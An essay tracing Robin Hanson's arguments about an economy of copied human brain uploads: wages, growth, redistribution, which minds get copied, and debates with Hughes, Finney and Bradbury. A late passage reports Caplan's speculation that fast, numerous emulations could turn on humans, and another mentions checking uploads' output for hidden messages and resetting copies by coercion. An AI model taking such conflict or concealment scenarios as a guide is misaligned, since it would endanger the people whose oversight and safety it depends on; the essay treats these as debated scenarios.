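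The bioethicist James Hughes, who had criticised the 1994 article in a book, debated Hanson by email in 2006. He asked why minimum wages and safety laws couldn't raise upload pay, as they do for human workers. Hanson answered that a law that raised pay far above the cost of making an upload would prevent most uploads from existing. In the illustration, with capital fixed, a law that let wages fall only by half would leave room for eight times as many workers, rather than a thousand times as many.

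Hughes agreed that regulation would mean fewer uploads, but didn't mind, because he thought only people who already exist have rights. Hanson then questioned whether such a law could be enforced, since the further it holds wages above their unregulated level, the more people gain by breaking it. He found it hard to imagine a government raising upload wages more than tenfold. His example, a rise from $1 a year to $10, was hypothetical, and he gave no evidence for the tenfold limit.

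### When machines raise wages

Until the 1990s, machines had mostly raised wages, and Hanson needed to explain why uploads would be different. In September 1998 he told the list, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), that he had finally done a formal analysis, covering both uploads and AIs. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard growth model, in which output depends on the general level of technology, labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, including education. Hanson's only change is to make labour H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace it.

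As long as such machines cost more than people, nobody buys them and U is zero. As ordinary computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and output per person rises. In this model, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per person, so it rises too.

Once a machine worker is as cheap as a human one, investors buy machine workers for as long as the wage is higher than what they cost to own. Competition then ties the wage to that cost:

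wage = P × (interest rate + rate at which P is falling)

P is the price of the machine. A falling price adds to the cost of owning the machine because an investor who waits can buy the same one for less. If computer prices halve every two years, P falls at a rate of about 35% a year. At 5% interest, a $100,000 machine costs nearly $40,000 a year to own. Two years later, the price of a new machine and the wage have both halved.

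The model also predicts much faster growth, because firms can add machine workers as quickly as they need them and computers improve faster than other technology. Hanson assumed that labour received a quarter of output and that computer prices halved every two years:

| Who can do the work | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
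| Machines can do most jobs, but 5% of output still pays for human-only work | 27 months |

Hanson called his assumptions conservative. When J. Maxwell Legg questioned them on the list in October 1998, Hanson explained that he wanted something like a lower limit on growth, so he had left out the possibility that faster growth speeds up invention. But he also assumed that new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out, and both assumptions make growth look faster.

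Real machines take over jobs one at a time, so the paper also covers jobs ranging from those where humans have little advantage to those where they have a lot. Doing one job better makes the others more valuable. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives cars as an example. Mass production in the 1920s raised the pay of machinists and car designers, because there were far more cars to design and build. It lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands, whom cars replaced. Whether human wages rise or fall overall depends on which effect is stronger.

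Hanson compared jobs to a landscape, where height represents the human advantage and the sea covers the jobs that machines do better. As machines get cheaper, the sea rises. For most of history it flooded only a little land at a time, and the remaining land became more valuable. Uploads would change this because their abilities at most tasks are close to a human's, so most jobs would lie on a wide plateau that a small further rise would flood. In the 1998 paper, Hanson supposed that the human advantage is only three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years, if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year.

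Humans might keep some jobs. If rich people keep spending a fixed share of their income on service from real humans, wages for that work rise with total output. Human wages could also keep rising if the human advantage in the last few jobs is large enough.

Later economists have reached similar results about AI. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) found that if computers can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do a person's job. That wage could be high if the computing is expensive or has very profitable uses elsewhere. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, points out that wages can rise even when production no longer needs people, as long as machines and people aren't perfect substitutes. This exception protects wages less against uploads than against other machines, because an upload is a model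 of a human worker and should be about as close a substitute as a machine can be.

### What speed would do

Uploads could also run faster than people. The tiny bodies in Hanson's 1994 article came from his earlier *Lillipution Uploads* (1992). He wanted uploads to be able to do physical work in a world that still looked familiar, and he thought a million slower minds would often be more useful than one extremely fast one. He imagined shrinking a six-foot person until the brain cavity was just large enough for the hardware, half memory and half processors, at the sizes Drexler had estimated.

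With 10^15 bits of memory, the body is 6.8 millimetres tall. Smaller limbs move faster in proportion, so it moves 266 times as fast as ours. If the mind needs 10^15 instructions per second to run at human speed, the processors can run it at 640 times human speed, but they then give off 56 watts. Hanson thought this rather hot for uploads living in air. By his formula, heat falls with the square of the processors' speed, so slowing the mind to match the body reduces the heat to about 10 watts, compared with 16 in the 1994 article.

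These results depend heavily on how much computing a brain needs. Leitl's 1997 figures were 10^17 bits and 10^20 operations per second. With those figures, Hanson's formulas give an upload about 3 centimetres tall that gives off more than 5,000 watts and thinks more slowly than a human.

Hanson didn't expect running uploads much faster than humans to be worth the cost at first. Most of an early upload's colleagues would be human, and most of the physical processes it managed would run at human speed, so a fast upload would waste expensive hardware time waiting for them. Fast minds would become more economical once whole communities of uploads ran at the same speed.

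An upload's speed also affects how it experiences interest rates. To an upload running at 260 times human speed, a calendar year feels like 260 years. An investment that pays 5% a calendar year would therefore seem to pay about 0.02% per subjective year, giving the upload little reason to wait for the return. But if fast uploads can increase wealth faster in proportion to their thinking speed, Hanson expected market interest rates to rise in the same proportion. In the extreme case, an investment would earn 5% every 34 hours. A dollar invested for a calendar year would grow to more than $300,000, so anyone living at human speed would have a very strong reason to save.

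An investment could grow like this only if factories, mines and transport sped up along with the uploads who run them. Some physical steps, such as waiting for concrete to set, take just as long however fast the builder thinks.

### Whether the economy could absorb the copies

In October 2004 Hal Finney posted an essay Hanson had written that year to the list's successor. In it, Hanson predicted that the world economy would move to a new kind of growth within about seventy years and then double every week or two. Finney asked how this fitted with *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, where Hanson (1998) had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, and that no single new technology was likely to cause very rapid growth soon.

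The earlier paper gives two reasons why improving one kind of capital does little for overall growth. Production needs many different inputs, so improving one of them soon leaves the others as bottlenecks. Free electricity, for example, would have only a minor effect at first, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Investors also race to be first with any promising project, so they start it as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, which uses up the extra profit. To speed up the whole economy, a technology has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone is still willing to fund, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

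According to the 2004 essay, about 70% of the world's income pays for human labour, so anything that makes labour much cheaper affects nearly every project, including the worst ones. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson contrasted this with nanotechnology, which would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, a sector that made up less than 10% of the American economy. Copying would also remove a bottleneck he identified in 1998, the slow training of people who understand both computers and the business that uses them.

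This is a good answer about how widely uploads would matter, but a weaker one about how quickly. Hanson's own 1998 list of necessary inputs included land, raw materials, energy, waste disposal sites and regulatory approval, and cheap lawyers can't produce most of these. He had also warned that physical processes might limit the pace no matter how fast computers became.

Hanson relied mainly on history to estimate the speed of the change. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming, and that the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. In an April 2000 post, he suggested that the change to farming was sharp because farming replaced hunting, while industry arrived more smoothly because it mostly complemented farming. Uploads would replace workers, which suggests a sharp change. But on these estimates, even a change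 as gradual as the industrial revolution would be quick. In the 2004 essay's example, growth rises from 6% in 2040 to 14% in 2043 and 500% in 2046, though two earlier transitions are very little evidence for such precise numbers.

If the economy absorbed uploads slowly, that would weaken Hanson's forecast of growth more than his forecast of wages. Human wages would fall slowly if factories took decades to build enough hardware for uploads, or if firms were slow to hire them. But if copies multiplied quickly while buildings, mines and power stations did not, each worker would have less to work with, and wages would fall faster than in a booming economy.

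## Who would gain from an upload economy

In 1994 Hanson argued that allowing uploads and copying could make almost everyone better off, because total wealth would rise even as people's ability to earn a wage lost most of its value. He took total wealth to mean the market value of everything that produces income, including land, company shares and the skills of people and uploads.

He had in mind somebody who hasn't uploaded and owns a typical mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend money to uploads. Her wage falls, but her other income rises by more, so she can stop working and still get richer every year. Her family owns a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth, but that wealth grows very fast.

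### What the claim depends on

A worker would gain from an upload economy only if she owned something besides her skills. Hanson expected that just before uploads arrived, most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work, which uploads would make less valuable. He therefore wanted financial institutions that let people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He warned that tax laws encouraged people to put their savings into a house, and that people who could spread their savings might fail to do so and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

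Uploads must also repay their loans. Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole copy family at once. Both methods would have to be legal.

If voters demanded action, Hanson wanted politicians to tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. He admitted that it would be hard to identify the losers and that governments had often failed to make such deals.

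### A person with capital and a person without

In the earlier illustration, copying multiplies the number of workers by 1,000 while capital stays fixed. Wages fall to a tenth of their old level and the return on capital rises a hundredfold. Suppose humans own all the capital, which starts at one unit per worker.

| | Income before copying | Income after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Worker with average capital | 1.00 | 33.4 |
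| Worker with no capital | 0.67 | 0.067 |

The first worker becomes 33 times richer, and the second loses nine-tenths of their income. A worker needs only about 1.8% of the average capital holding to break even, since 0.018 units of capital earn an extra 0.6, the amount lost in wages. To restore every human's old wage, a government would need only 1.8% of all income from capital, or about 0.9% of the copies' wages.

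Many people are below even this low threshold. The economist Philip Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no shares in 2022. He is writing about AI that can replace all labour, but the ownership figures matter just as much for uploads.

The kind of capital a family owns also matters, though the illustration assumes that every unit earns the same return. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell argues that a cheap house would gain very little from automation because it isn't used to make computers or robots. A family whose wealth is mostly in such a house could therefore own much more than 1.8% of the average and still lose.

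### Finney's objection

On 15 July 2000 Finney told the list he was concerned about the uploads' quality of life. Hanson had written that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because they would have chosen to be many poorer copies instead of one richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children.

Finney doubted that their choices showed this. Each upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. Yet each might still make one or two copies of itself, perhaps because somebody paid it to. If they all did, they would end up in the second world, even though each had acted rationally. Finney thought uploads could be trapped into giving up their quality of life while people who had not uploaded benefited.

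Total pay in both of Finney's worlds is $1 billion. If that total can't grow, the 1,001st copy earns about $999,000, all of it from the pay of the other copies, which each lose about $999. The upload that made the new copy loses only that $999, so it has little reason to stop copying, even though copying adds nothing to uploads' combined pay.

Under the production formula, with capital fixed, going from a thousand copies to a million would cut each copy's pay from $1 million to $100,000, not to Finney's $1,000, and total pay would rise to $100 billion. About a third of the 1,001st copy's earnings would come from lower pay for the others, and the rest would add to the total. Finney's figures therefore fit a trade whose customers spend a fixed sum, such as contract law, better than a whole economy. But his objection doesn't depend on total pay staying constant, because an upload might also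 prefer $1 million to $100,000. A family of copies could agree to stop at a thousand, but it couldn't make rival families stop.

Finney also asked whether copying would still make everyone rich if the uploads' welfare counted equally and they received a share of any redistribution, or whether the riches came from transferring the copies' value to people who had not uploaded.

In the illustration, 1,000 workers produce 100 units of output, so equal shares would be 0.1 each. A copy would gain, since it was earning 0.067, but a human with average capital would lose, having had an income of 1 before copying began. Humans come out ahead only if they receive more than ten times an equal share. Equal payments to every copy would also encourage more copying, because each new copy would bring in another payment. Finney was right to suspect that humans would be rich only if they did not share equally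 with uploads.

### Losses that are somebody else's gain

Hanson replied within the hour with an argument about externalities, which are costs or benefits that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. When a factory poisons a river, nobody gains what the fishermen lose, but when a new competitor lowers prices, buyers save what existing sellers lose. Economists call the second case a pecuniary externality and don't count it as waste. Hanson said the same reasoning applied to children and copies. He drew on research in population economics and recommended Steven Landsburg's *Fair Play*, which argues that an additional productive person benefits others on balance. In his view, opponents of larger populations mainly relied on ethical rules such as maximising wealth per head, however few people that would leave.

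This is a good answer to the charge that copying wastes resources. In Finney's example, the $999 that each copy loses goes to customers, who also get the work of an additional copy. But Finney had asked whether the uploads would like the result, and they are the ones selling their labour. The uploads also buy things, but the illustration already allows for that by measuring wages by how much output they can buy.

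The reply also covers only effects that work through prices. Bohn and Stuart (2015), in *Calculation of a Population Externality*, point out that when people cause real externalities, such as climate damage from greenhouse gases, each birth causes one too, and an efficient policy would tax or subsidise having children. The same would apply to copies that ran on electricity from polluting power stations.

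### Bradbury's question and Hanson's five steps

Bradbury pointed out that people don't normally expect to compete with their children. He expected to live long enough to do so, and asked why he should let anyone copy his skills. He thought people who expected copies to push them out of the market would want a significant return before happily accepting this, and asked whether Hanson's wage model included one.

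Hanson answered on 17 July with an argument in five steps:

1. Market competition allows some groups to lose.
2. In the simplest standard models, the winners gain more than the losers lose.
3. If somebody could identify each person's gain or loss, they could arrange transfers that left everyone better off.
4. Usually nobody arranges such transfers, though taxes or court settlements sometimes do.
5. Even without transfers, people could come out ahead by diversifying their assets enough.

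According to the third step, there would be enough money to compensate everyone, but according to the fourth, usually nobody pays such compensation. The claim that people would benefit therefore depends on the fifth step, which is sound advice for people with savings. A worker without savings can sell only a share of future wages, and buyers will pay a good price for that only while they expect the wages to last. The worker must therefore sell before uploads look likely, when the danger is easiest to ignore.

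Hanson later proposed a cheaper form of protection on his blog, Overcoming Bias. A financial firm would split an index fund into two assets. One would pay out only if machines took most jobs by a certain date, and the other only if they didn't. Workers would buy the first and investors the second. If investors thought there was a 5% chance of mass unemployment, a worker might pay about $5 for a claim on $100 of shares. People who could never afford the shares could then afford protection, but somebody would still have to persuade them to buy it in time.

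A rise in average wealth does not mean that every individual gains. A list member called xgl argued that "we must (on average) all become wealthier" as long as every new mind makes more than it uses up, and concluded that falling wages were at worst a non-issue. In the illustration, the average human's income rises from 1 to 33.4, but the average falls from 1 to 0.1 if it includes the copies, and a worker who owns nothing does not share in the human gain. Hanson later told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that all humans would have to retire but that "collectively, humans are rich", which could be true even if a quarter of them had nothing to retire on.

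### Comparing a copy's life with no life

Hanson had told Finney that there was a redistribution under which "every creature, upload or not, is better off by allowing uploads". For a human, being better off meant having more than before. Most copies would not exist without copying, so they had no earlier income to compare, but Hanson counted a life worth living as a gain over no life at all.

Hanson defended this in a 2006 debate with Hughes. A journal published it as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes held that nobody has a duty to create more people. Hanson replied that he was glad others had created him and thought they had done something good. Hughes asked whether he accepted the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Hanson said it had never seemed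 repugnant to him.

Someone can agree with Hanson about this and still find his comparison incomplete, because a copy of a well-paid lawyer remembers being well paid, while a newborn has never been rich. Under the pattern view, the copy is the lawyer, and she has lost her job, her spouse and her paintings. Corbin, who expected to wake up as all of his duplicates, should therefore compare a copy's life with his earlier life rather than with not existing. Hanson's comparison works best for people who think a copy is someone new, but even for them it leaves out existing uploads whose pay falls because others make copies.

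### Whether voters would allow it

The day before he raised his objection about wages, Finney predicted that uploads would never get the chance to compete freely. He thought much of the opposition to immigration came from people's dislike of losing their jobs, and that uploads would seem far more threatening than immigrants. Workers would vote for restrictions before they let uploads replace them. He also expected moral objections to grow stronger where they suited people's economic interests. If the law recognised uploads as people, companies might profit much less from them, and if scanning killed the original, governments would have to change the law a great deal before anyone could scan people for profit.

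Hanson agreed that this was plausible, as were many other scenarios. He thought it depended partly on how much people owned besides their wages, and partly on competition between countries. He asked how hard other countries would try to stop uploads if one country allowed them and most of its citizens got rich. In 1994 he had gone further, writing that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploads until some country developed them.

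Bradbury suggested that environmentalists might persuade customers to prefer services from "real" people. Hanson called this crazy, since a human might cost $50,000 a year and an upload $500. Hanson was probably right about customers, but Finney was talking about voters. People who buy cheap imports may still vote for tariffs, because a tariff might save their jobs and shopping elsewhere wouldn't.

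Competition between countries is a better reply, because a country that banned uploads would fall behind its neighbours. But this would persuade voters to allow uploads only if most people in the neighbouring countries were visibly better off. If a few owners took nearly all the gains, the neighbours' example would strengthen the case for a ban.

### The case against delay

Hanson also argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make the outcome less equal. Computers would keep improving while politicians delayed scanning, so the first uploads would be cheap to copy and could run very fast when they arrived. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete. The change would also be more sudden, increasing the risk of war and social unrest. He therefore suggested speeding up research on uploading.

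This works only if a delay slows scanning more than it slows computers. Hanson's promise that almost everyone could gain depended on new funds, loan laws and perhaps taxes. Delay would allow time to set these up, a benefit he left out. In the 2006 debate, Hughes wanted governments to slow the transition if the economy began to double every few weeks, because he thought such rapid change would be dangerous and undemocratic.

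### Keeping the peace with uploads

Humans can live on their investments only if uploads respect their ownership. Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize everything, and compared this to short people deciding to kill all the tall people. He wrote that short people don't do this because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or between slaves and their owners.

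He concluded that uploads should live and work among ordinary people, and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thought it would be unwise to banish them to space or the oceans, tax them especially heavily or treat them as property.

Hanson's later scenario looks more like the separation he had warned against. In *The Age of Em*, as Bryan Caplan quotes it on Econlib (2016), humans "live far from the em cities" and mostly enjoy a comfortable retirement. Caplan doubted that this would last. In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that if emulations think like people, they would probably do terrible things to the first humans to meet them. He reasoned that emulations would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. They would also think so fast that even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up to a very high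 risk within one human lifetime.

Uploads running 260 times as fast as humans, the speed in Hanson's 1994 article, would go through 260 generations of 30 subjective years each in 30 calendar years. If each generation had a 1% chance of going to war with humans, the chance of avoiding war across all 260 would be about 7%. The 1% is invented, and a long peace might make later wars less likely, though Caplan expected the risk to rise as uploads developed their own identity. Speed also makes Hanson's remedy harder to apply, since one minute of a human friend's speech would last more than four hours for an upload.

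### The argument with Hughes over redistribution

Hughes described the 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as a "dismal, elitist utopia" in which a few successful uploads ruled over masses working for subsistence wages. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and replied on the World Transhumanist Association's email list.

Hanson denied predicting any ruling elite. He said that his scenario was consistent with either high or low inequality among uploads, and that he had mainly been forecasting, not recommending. Economists usually start with a simple model that has little regulation, then add policies to see what changes. He also rejected the label "libertarian economist". Hughes pointed to the article's wording, which recommended taxing uploads "at worse" and only if voters forced politicians to act. He took this as a grudging concession. He himself considered redistribution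 essential and favoured a basic income for everyone.

Hanson was right that the article contains no ruling elite, but Hughes was right that it treats redistribution as a concession. Hanson's closing remarks in the debate confirm this, since he called a transfer from uploads to humans an unfortunate but perhaps politically necessary transfer "from poor to rich". His reason, which Hughes hadn't expected, was that uploads were poorer than humans when each copy was counted separately.

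He therefore kept asking Hughes whom he wanted to tax and whom he wanted to help. "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you," Hughes answered. Hanson thought this was too vague, because different measures pick out different people as poor:

- By income per head, the poorest are the heavily copied uploads.
- By the total wealth of a copy family, those same uploads may be among the richest.
- By income compared with the cost of staying alive, some humans are poorer than any upload.
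- If people who might exist also count, the poorest are the uploads whom a law prevents anyone from making.

When pressed further, Hughes admitted he didn't know whether a copy family should count as one very rich individual or a vast number of poor ones. He suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people, since they would soon diverge. He also thought humans who refused to upload had a weaker claim to aid, because they had turned down a cheaper way to live. Hughes partly agreed, comparing them to people who might one day refuse a cure for a disability.

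The tax takes from poor uploads, as Hanson describes, only if their numbers don't adjust. Suppose that uploads keep making copies until take-home pay falls to the lowest level they will accept, 0.067 in the illustration. A 1% tax on copies' wages can't push take-home pay below that level, so uploads make fewer copies. The number of workers ends up about 3% lower and the return on capital about 2% lower, while the tax raises enough to restore every human's old wage. The copies that are never made lose out, as do owners of capital, though the owners are still far richer than before.

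A small tax would also be easier to enforce than a high minimum wage. Hanson asked Hughes to imagine that hardware for an upload costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay $1,000,000 a year in wages, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. His copies won't complain to the authorities. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload efficiently, and no country could be allowed to opt out. Hughes agreed that this would require global governance. A 1% tax would still tempt people to cheat, but evading it would save them far less than evading a minimum wage set at a hundred times the cost of hardware.

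## Which minds would be copied

If most workers were copies of a few people, those people's values would shape the whole economy. Hanson argued in 1994 that competition would select these people partly for their values, by which he meant all their preferences, desires and moral convictions.

In his view, natural selection already acts on human values. He cited the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart for the idea that if children inherit their parents' values, a species will eventually want whatever produces the largest population its technology can support. On this account, people like comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship because those tastes helped our ancestors multiply. But selection is too slow to keep up with how fast the world now changes, because children take decades to raise and pick up many values from people other than their parents.

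An upload can immediately make an adult copy of itself with exactly the same values. Hanson concluded that selection would therefore catch up with changing conditions again.

### How competition would choose

Each time the pay for a job fell, some uploads would decide that another copy was not worth making, while others would keep copying themselves. This would select for capable people who would work for little and who valued life even when it was hard. Hanson measured pay by output rather than by the hour, so an upload who wanted $20 an hour could outcompete one who asked for $10 by working three times as fast.

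Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with few demands who can adapt to strange conditions, since they would be the most likely to repay the cost of a copy's brain and body. Hanson told readers who hoped to be among them to ask how much they would value a hard and alien life, how quickly they could learn new skills, and whether they could get along with people like themselves.

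Once copies of the most suitable early uploads had taken over, further change would depend on how far a person's values can shift with age or under pressure. Hanson mentioned, without advocating it, a cruder method in which an experimenter would drug or torture a copy and start again from the same saved state if the result was disappointing. He thought somebody would do this if it worked, but suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary. He wrote that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, so members of a million-copy family might try hard to be different from each other. Lenders would then have more variety to choose from, but they couldn't rely on every copy to keep the original's values.

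### Reluctant and reckless copiers

Hanson expected selection to favour families that earned the highest long-term return on all their investments, including new copies, new skills and leisure, rather than those that made the most copies. In an invented example, three families each start with 100 units of wealth, and a copy costs one unit. The reluctant family makes no copies. The careful family keeps half its wealth in copies that earn more than they cost. The reckless family spends everything on copies, many of which can't find profitable work.

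| Family | Copies at first | Yearly return | Wealth after 20 years | Copies after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0 | 5% | 265 | 0 |
| Careful | 50 | 20% | 3,834 | 1,917 |
| Reckless | 100 | −5% | 36 | 36 |

The reckless family is the largest for about three years. The reluctant family more than doubles its wealth, but its share of the total falls from a third to about 6%. Hanson described such a family as "a rich but marginalized lineage". He put it more attractively in a passage that Broderick quotes, saying that someone who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into fabulous wealth for a few descendants.

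A family reluctant to make copies falls behind in wealth only while copies earn more than other investments. Competition should eventually push the return on a new copy down to the return on other assets. After that, a reluctant family that saves as much as its rivals would keep its share of the wealth, though it would still be a tiny part of the population.

Attitudes to risk would evolve too. In a footnote, Hanson suggested that selection favours people who are roughly indifferent to risk over the long term, which seemed to him to imply that they value short-term returns logarithmically. Suppose a venture triples the stake half the time and loses it the other half, for an average gain of 50%. A family that puts everything into one such venture each year has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting ten years. If a thousand copies each back a separate venture, about half the ventures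 fail, but the family's wealth grows by roughly 50%. On a logarithmic scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a family with these values would let single copies gamble but never bet the whole fortune on one outcome.

Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even once it could, a child would usually be a worse investment than another trained adult.

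In July 2000 Finney asked why anyone would want countless copies of themselves who might end up in bonded servitude, living on subsistence wages and bored by a world that seemed to them to take centuries to change. He wondered whether Hanson was just early in adopting the drives that evolution would eventually give uploads. Hanson answered that he would enjoy knowing there were lots of him around and that he was "competitive" in evolution. He also wanted to create more lives worth living, even very poor ones, but not lives that the people living them would rather end. Under his own theory, these preferences made him a good candidate for copying.

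### The first few dozen people

In 1994 the typical upload was a lawyer who decided for herself whether to borrow money for a copy. Hanson (2000), in *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, put companies in charge instead. His premise had three parts:

- Running an upload becomes cheaper than paying a human wage.
- This happens while human labour is still highly valued, before strong AI.
- It also happens well before most people can afford to upload without destroying their brains.

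If all three hold, he argued, companies will make most of the first uploads, and those uploads will have a head start in filling jobs. The day before, Hanson had written that by the time gradual uploading arrived, "the game is basically over". Bradbury, who preferred gradual uploading, had teased Hanson about his theory that whoever gets to the playhouse first monopolises all the toys.

The size of the head start depends on how the price of scanning falls, and Hanson described two possibilities. In the first, the price drops overnight, from $100 billion for a destructive scan to $1,000 for a harmless one. Many people could then upload at about the same time and compete on fairly equal terms, though he doubted that the economy had enough niches for billions of distinct uploads. In the second, the price falls gradually until it becomes profitable to scan one person and make billions of copies.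 By the time millions of people can afford a scan, copies of the first few dozen people scanned may have taken almost all the jobs.

Hanson's 1994 article explains why latecomers would struggle to displace the first uploads. Early uploads would have more experience and lower costs, and customers would already know how well they worked. A latecomer would also have to repay the cost of a scan. Suppose interest is 5%, an upload costs $500 a year to run, and competition has pushed pay close to that. The interest on a $1 billion scan is $50 million a year. A newcomer with a million copies would need each copy to earn an extra $50 a year, so the copies would have to be about 10% better than the existing workers.

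Once a scan costs $1,000, however, the interest is only $50 a year, and a single copy that is 10% better can cover it. The first few dozen uploads would then face competition from the whole human race, and they are unlikely to include the best person for every job. Their experience might not protect them indefinitely. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad, or become less able to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, in which case investors would train only younger backups. A gradual fall in scanning costs would therefore give the first uploads a long lead, but others could still displace them.

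### Who would volunteer

The danger of the first scans would affect who volunteered. Hanson, a cryonics customer, offered himself for a destructive scan once it had a 90% chance of capturing the relevant information, ideally as judged by a betting market. He asked the researchers to consider stopping the simulation if he seemed to be in excessive pain. Emlyn, who would accept a 10% chance, thought anyone who waited for 90% was almost certain to miss the first wave.

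Emlyn had learned this from *Utopia*, an online strategy game with about 60,000 players. Emlyn estimated that about 5,000 of them were good enough to compete for the top 50 places. Careful players didn't get there, because so many others took 50-50 gambles that a few won several in a row. The winners were luckier than the gamblers who lost, but no better at the game. Likewise, if 50 people accept a scanning procedure that works one time in ten, the chance that at least one survives is over 99%. Hanson thought of modelling how low a chance of success people would accept, depending on how much they wanted copies, but said he didn't have time.

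### Objections to the corporate scenario

"What corporate president wouldn't want to just make copies of his best engineers?" Bradbury asked. But he doubted that a company could do it profitably, because the hardware would fill a room and be expensive to run. Links between brains and computers might also make human workers more productive, and nanotechnology might make living so cheap that people would work for less.

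Hanson replied that wages had been rising for centuries and computer costs had been falling rapidly for decades. Augmenting people would raise wages further, and uploads could use most of the same aids. He couldn't see how wages would fall faster than computer costs unless uploads or AI were already widespread. His argument is convincing about the direction of wages and computer costs, but it doesn't show that the two would cross before strong AI arrived, which his premise also requires.

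Bradbury thought investors might call the project a great idea at first, then turn against it once they realised that an upload could make 20 or 30 years of their own education and experience obsolete within a year. But that risk would also be a good reason to buy the company's shares, which would pay off just when the investors' skills lost their value.

Bradbury also questioned how useful the copies would be, asking, "What good do 15,000 copies of 1 accountant do me?" In a rapidly changing economy, he wanted workers who learned new skills faster than humans, and thought the best people to copy would be nanoengineers, molecular biologists or perhaps great scriptwriters. But copying them would soon create a glut. A company with 3,000 scriptwriters might need 3,000 directors, and he imagined firms offering 4,000 physicians and 3,000 scriptwriters for 400 nanoengineers.

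Hanson answered that if humans earned a lot, an upload who was as good as a human could earn as much. Rapid change would make adaptability more valuable, but for everyone. In 1994 he had also seen an advantage in large numbers of identical workers, who could build a shared reputation in a trade such as contract law. Bradbury's bottlenecks limit how many copies of one specialist a company can use, but a company short of directors can scan a director. That fits Hanson's forecast of a few dozen dominant people better than a forecast of one.

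Billy Brown objected that copying itself would be slow and expensive, but this fails because, as Hanson told him, the hard part is the scan. Hanson also dismissed Bradbury's idea that customers might insist on "real" people even if uploads cost a hundredth as much. He asked why nobody had persuaded everyone to prefer third-world or disabled labour.

McCluskey thought campaigns against slavery, child labour, human cloning and genetically modified food had a mixed record. He expected a boycott or ban to work best when people can easily see the offence and the offender has plenty of money to lose. The first company to make an upload would be in the headlines and could hardly claim it was an accident. Its first customers couldn't tell themselves that everyone else was already buying. McCluskey expected such pressure to delay uploading, though he couldn't say for how long. Hanson thought people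 would come to object on moral grounds mainly if uploads threatened their wages.

### A free agent or a slave

It was unclear what a company would own if it paid for the scan and the computer. Bradbury asked whether the upload would have human rights or be "a simple slave mind". An upload that was a free agent would need a Social Security number and have to pay taxes, and it might owe IBM large fees for the machine it ran on. It would also have ordinary human desires. Bradbury imagined one earning a fortune from software and spending it all on an interface that felt like a massage. Finney asked whether every copy would need its own number, and whether an upload would need a passport if somebody emailed it across a border.

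Hanson thought a company could avoid many of these problems by starting with a cryonics patient, who was already legally dead, and by keeping its uploads from dealing with customers in "human" ways. Most people seemed unable to accept that a machine could be conscious, and customers would see only software that did useful things.

Hanson then asked whom a company would choose if it spent a billion dollars on one scan and hoped to sell billions of copies. Since plenty of people are smart and tough enough, he thought it would look for someone "meek", who would accept a modest life, do the job smoothly without calling attention to it, and put up with being turned off. As long as the company treated this person reasonably, they would never think of complaining or revolting. They would also fit the public's half-conscious image of a docile servant and would not arouse fears of ambitious machines.

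Finney didn't think a company could hide a person inside a product. He argued that an upload doing intelligent work would probably have to use language, so somebody would need to check its output for messages such as "Help! I'm stuck in this box!", and no company could do that for software it sold everywhere. Hanson said he had meant that people wouldn't be confronted with the uploads, not that the uploads would be secret. He argued that people give to beggars but ignore charity letters, and that they buy goods from foreigners whose working conditions would outrage them if they existed next door. He thought people would find more grounds for regarding uploads as inhuman than slaveholders had for regarding black slaves that way. He was predicting this behaviour and had already conceded that it "might not be right".

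Finney and Hanson also disagreed about consent. Finney called experiments on cryonics patients "the height of immorality", because nobody could have told them what they were agreeing to. Hanson replied that this was true of almost any method of reviving them, and that many could consent in general terms. Another post in the thread proposed asking people on their deathbeds instead. The company would promise their families millions of dollars and give the volunteers full documentation, along with books by philosophers on whether the upload would be the same person.

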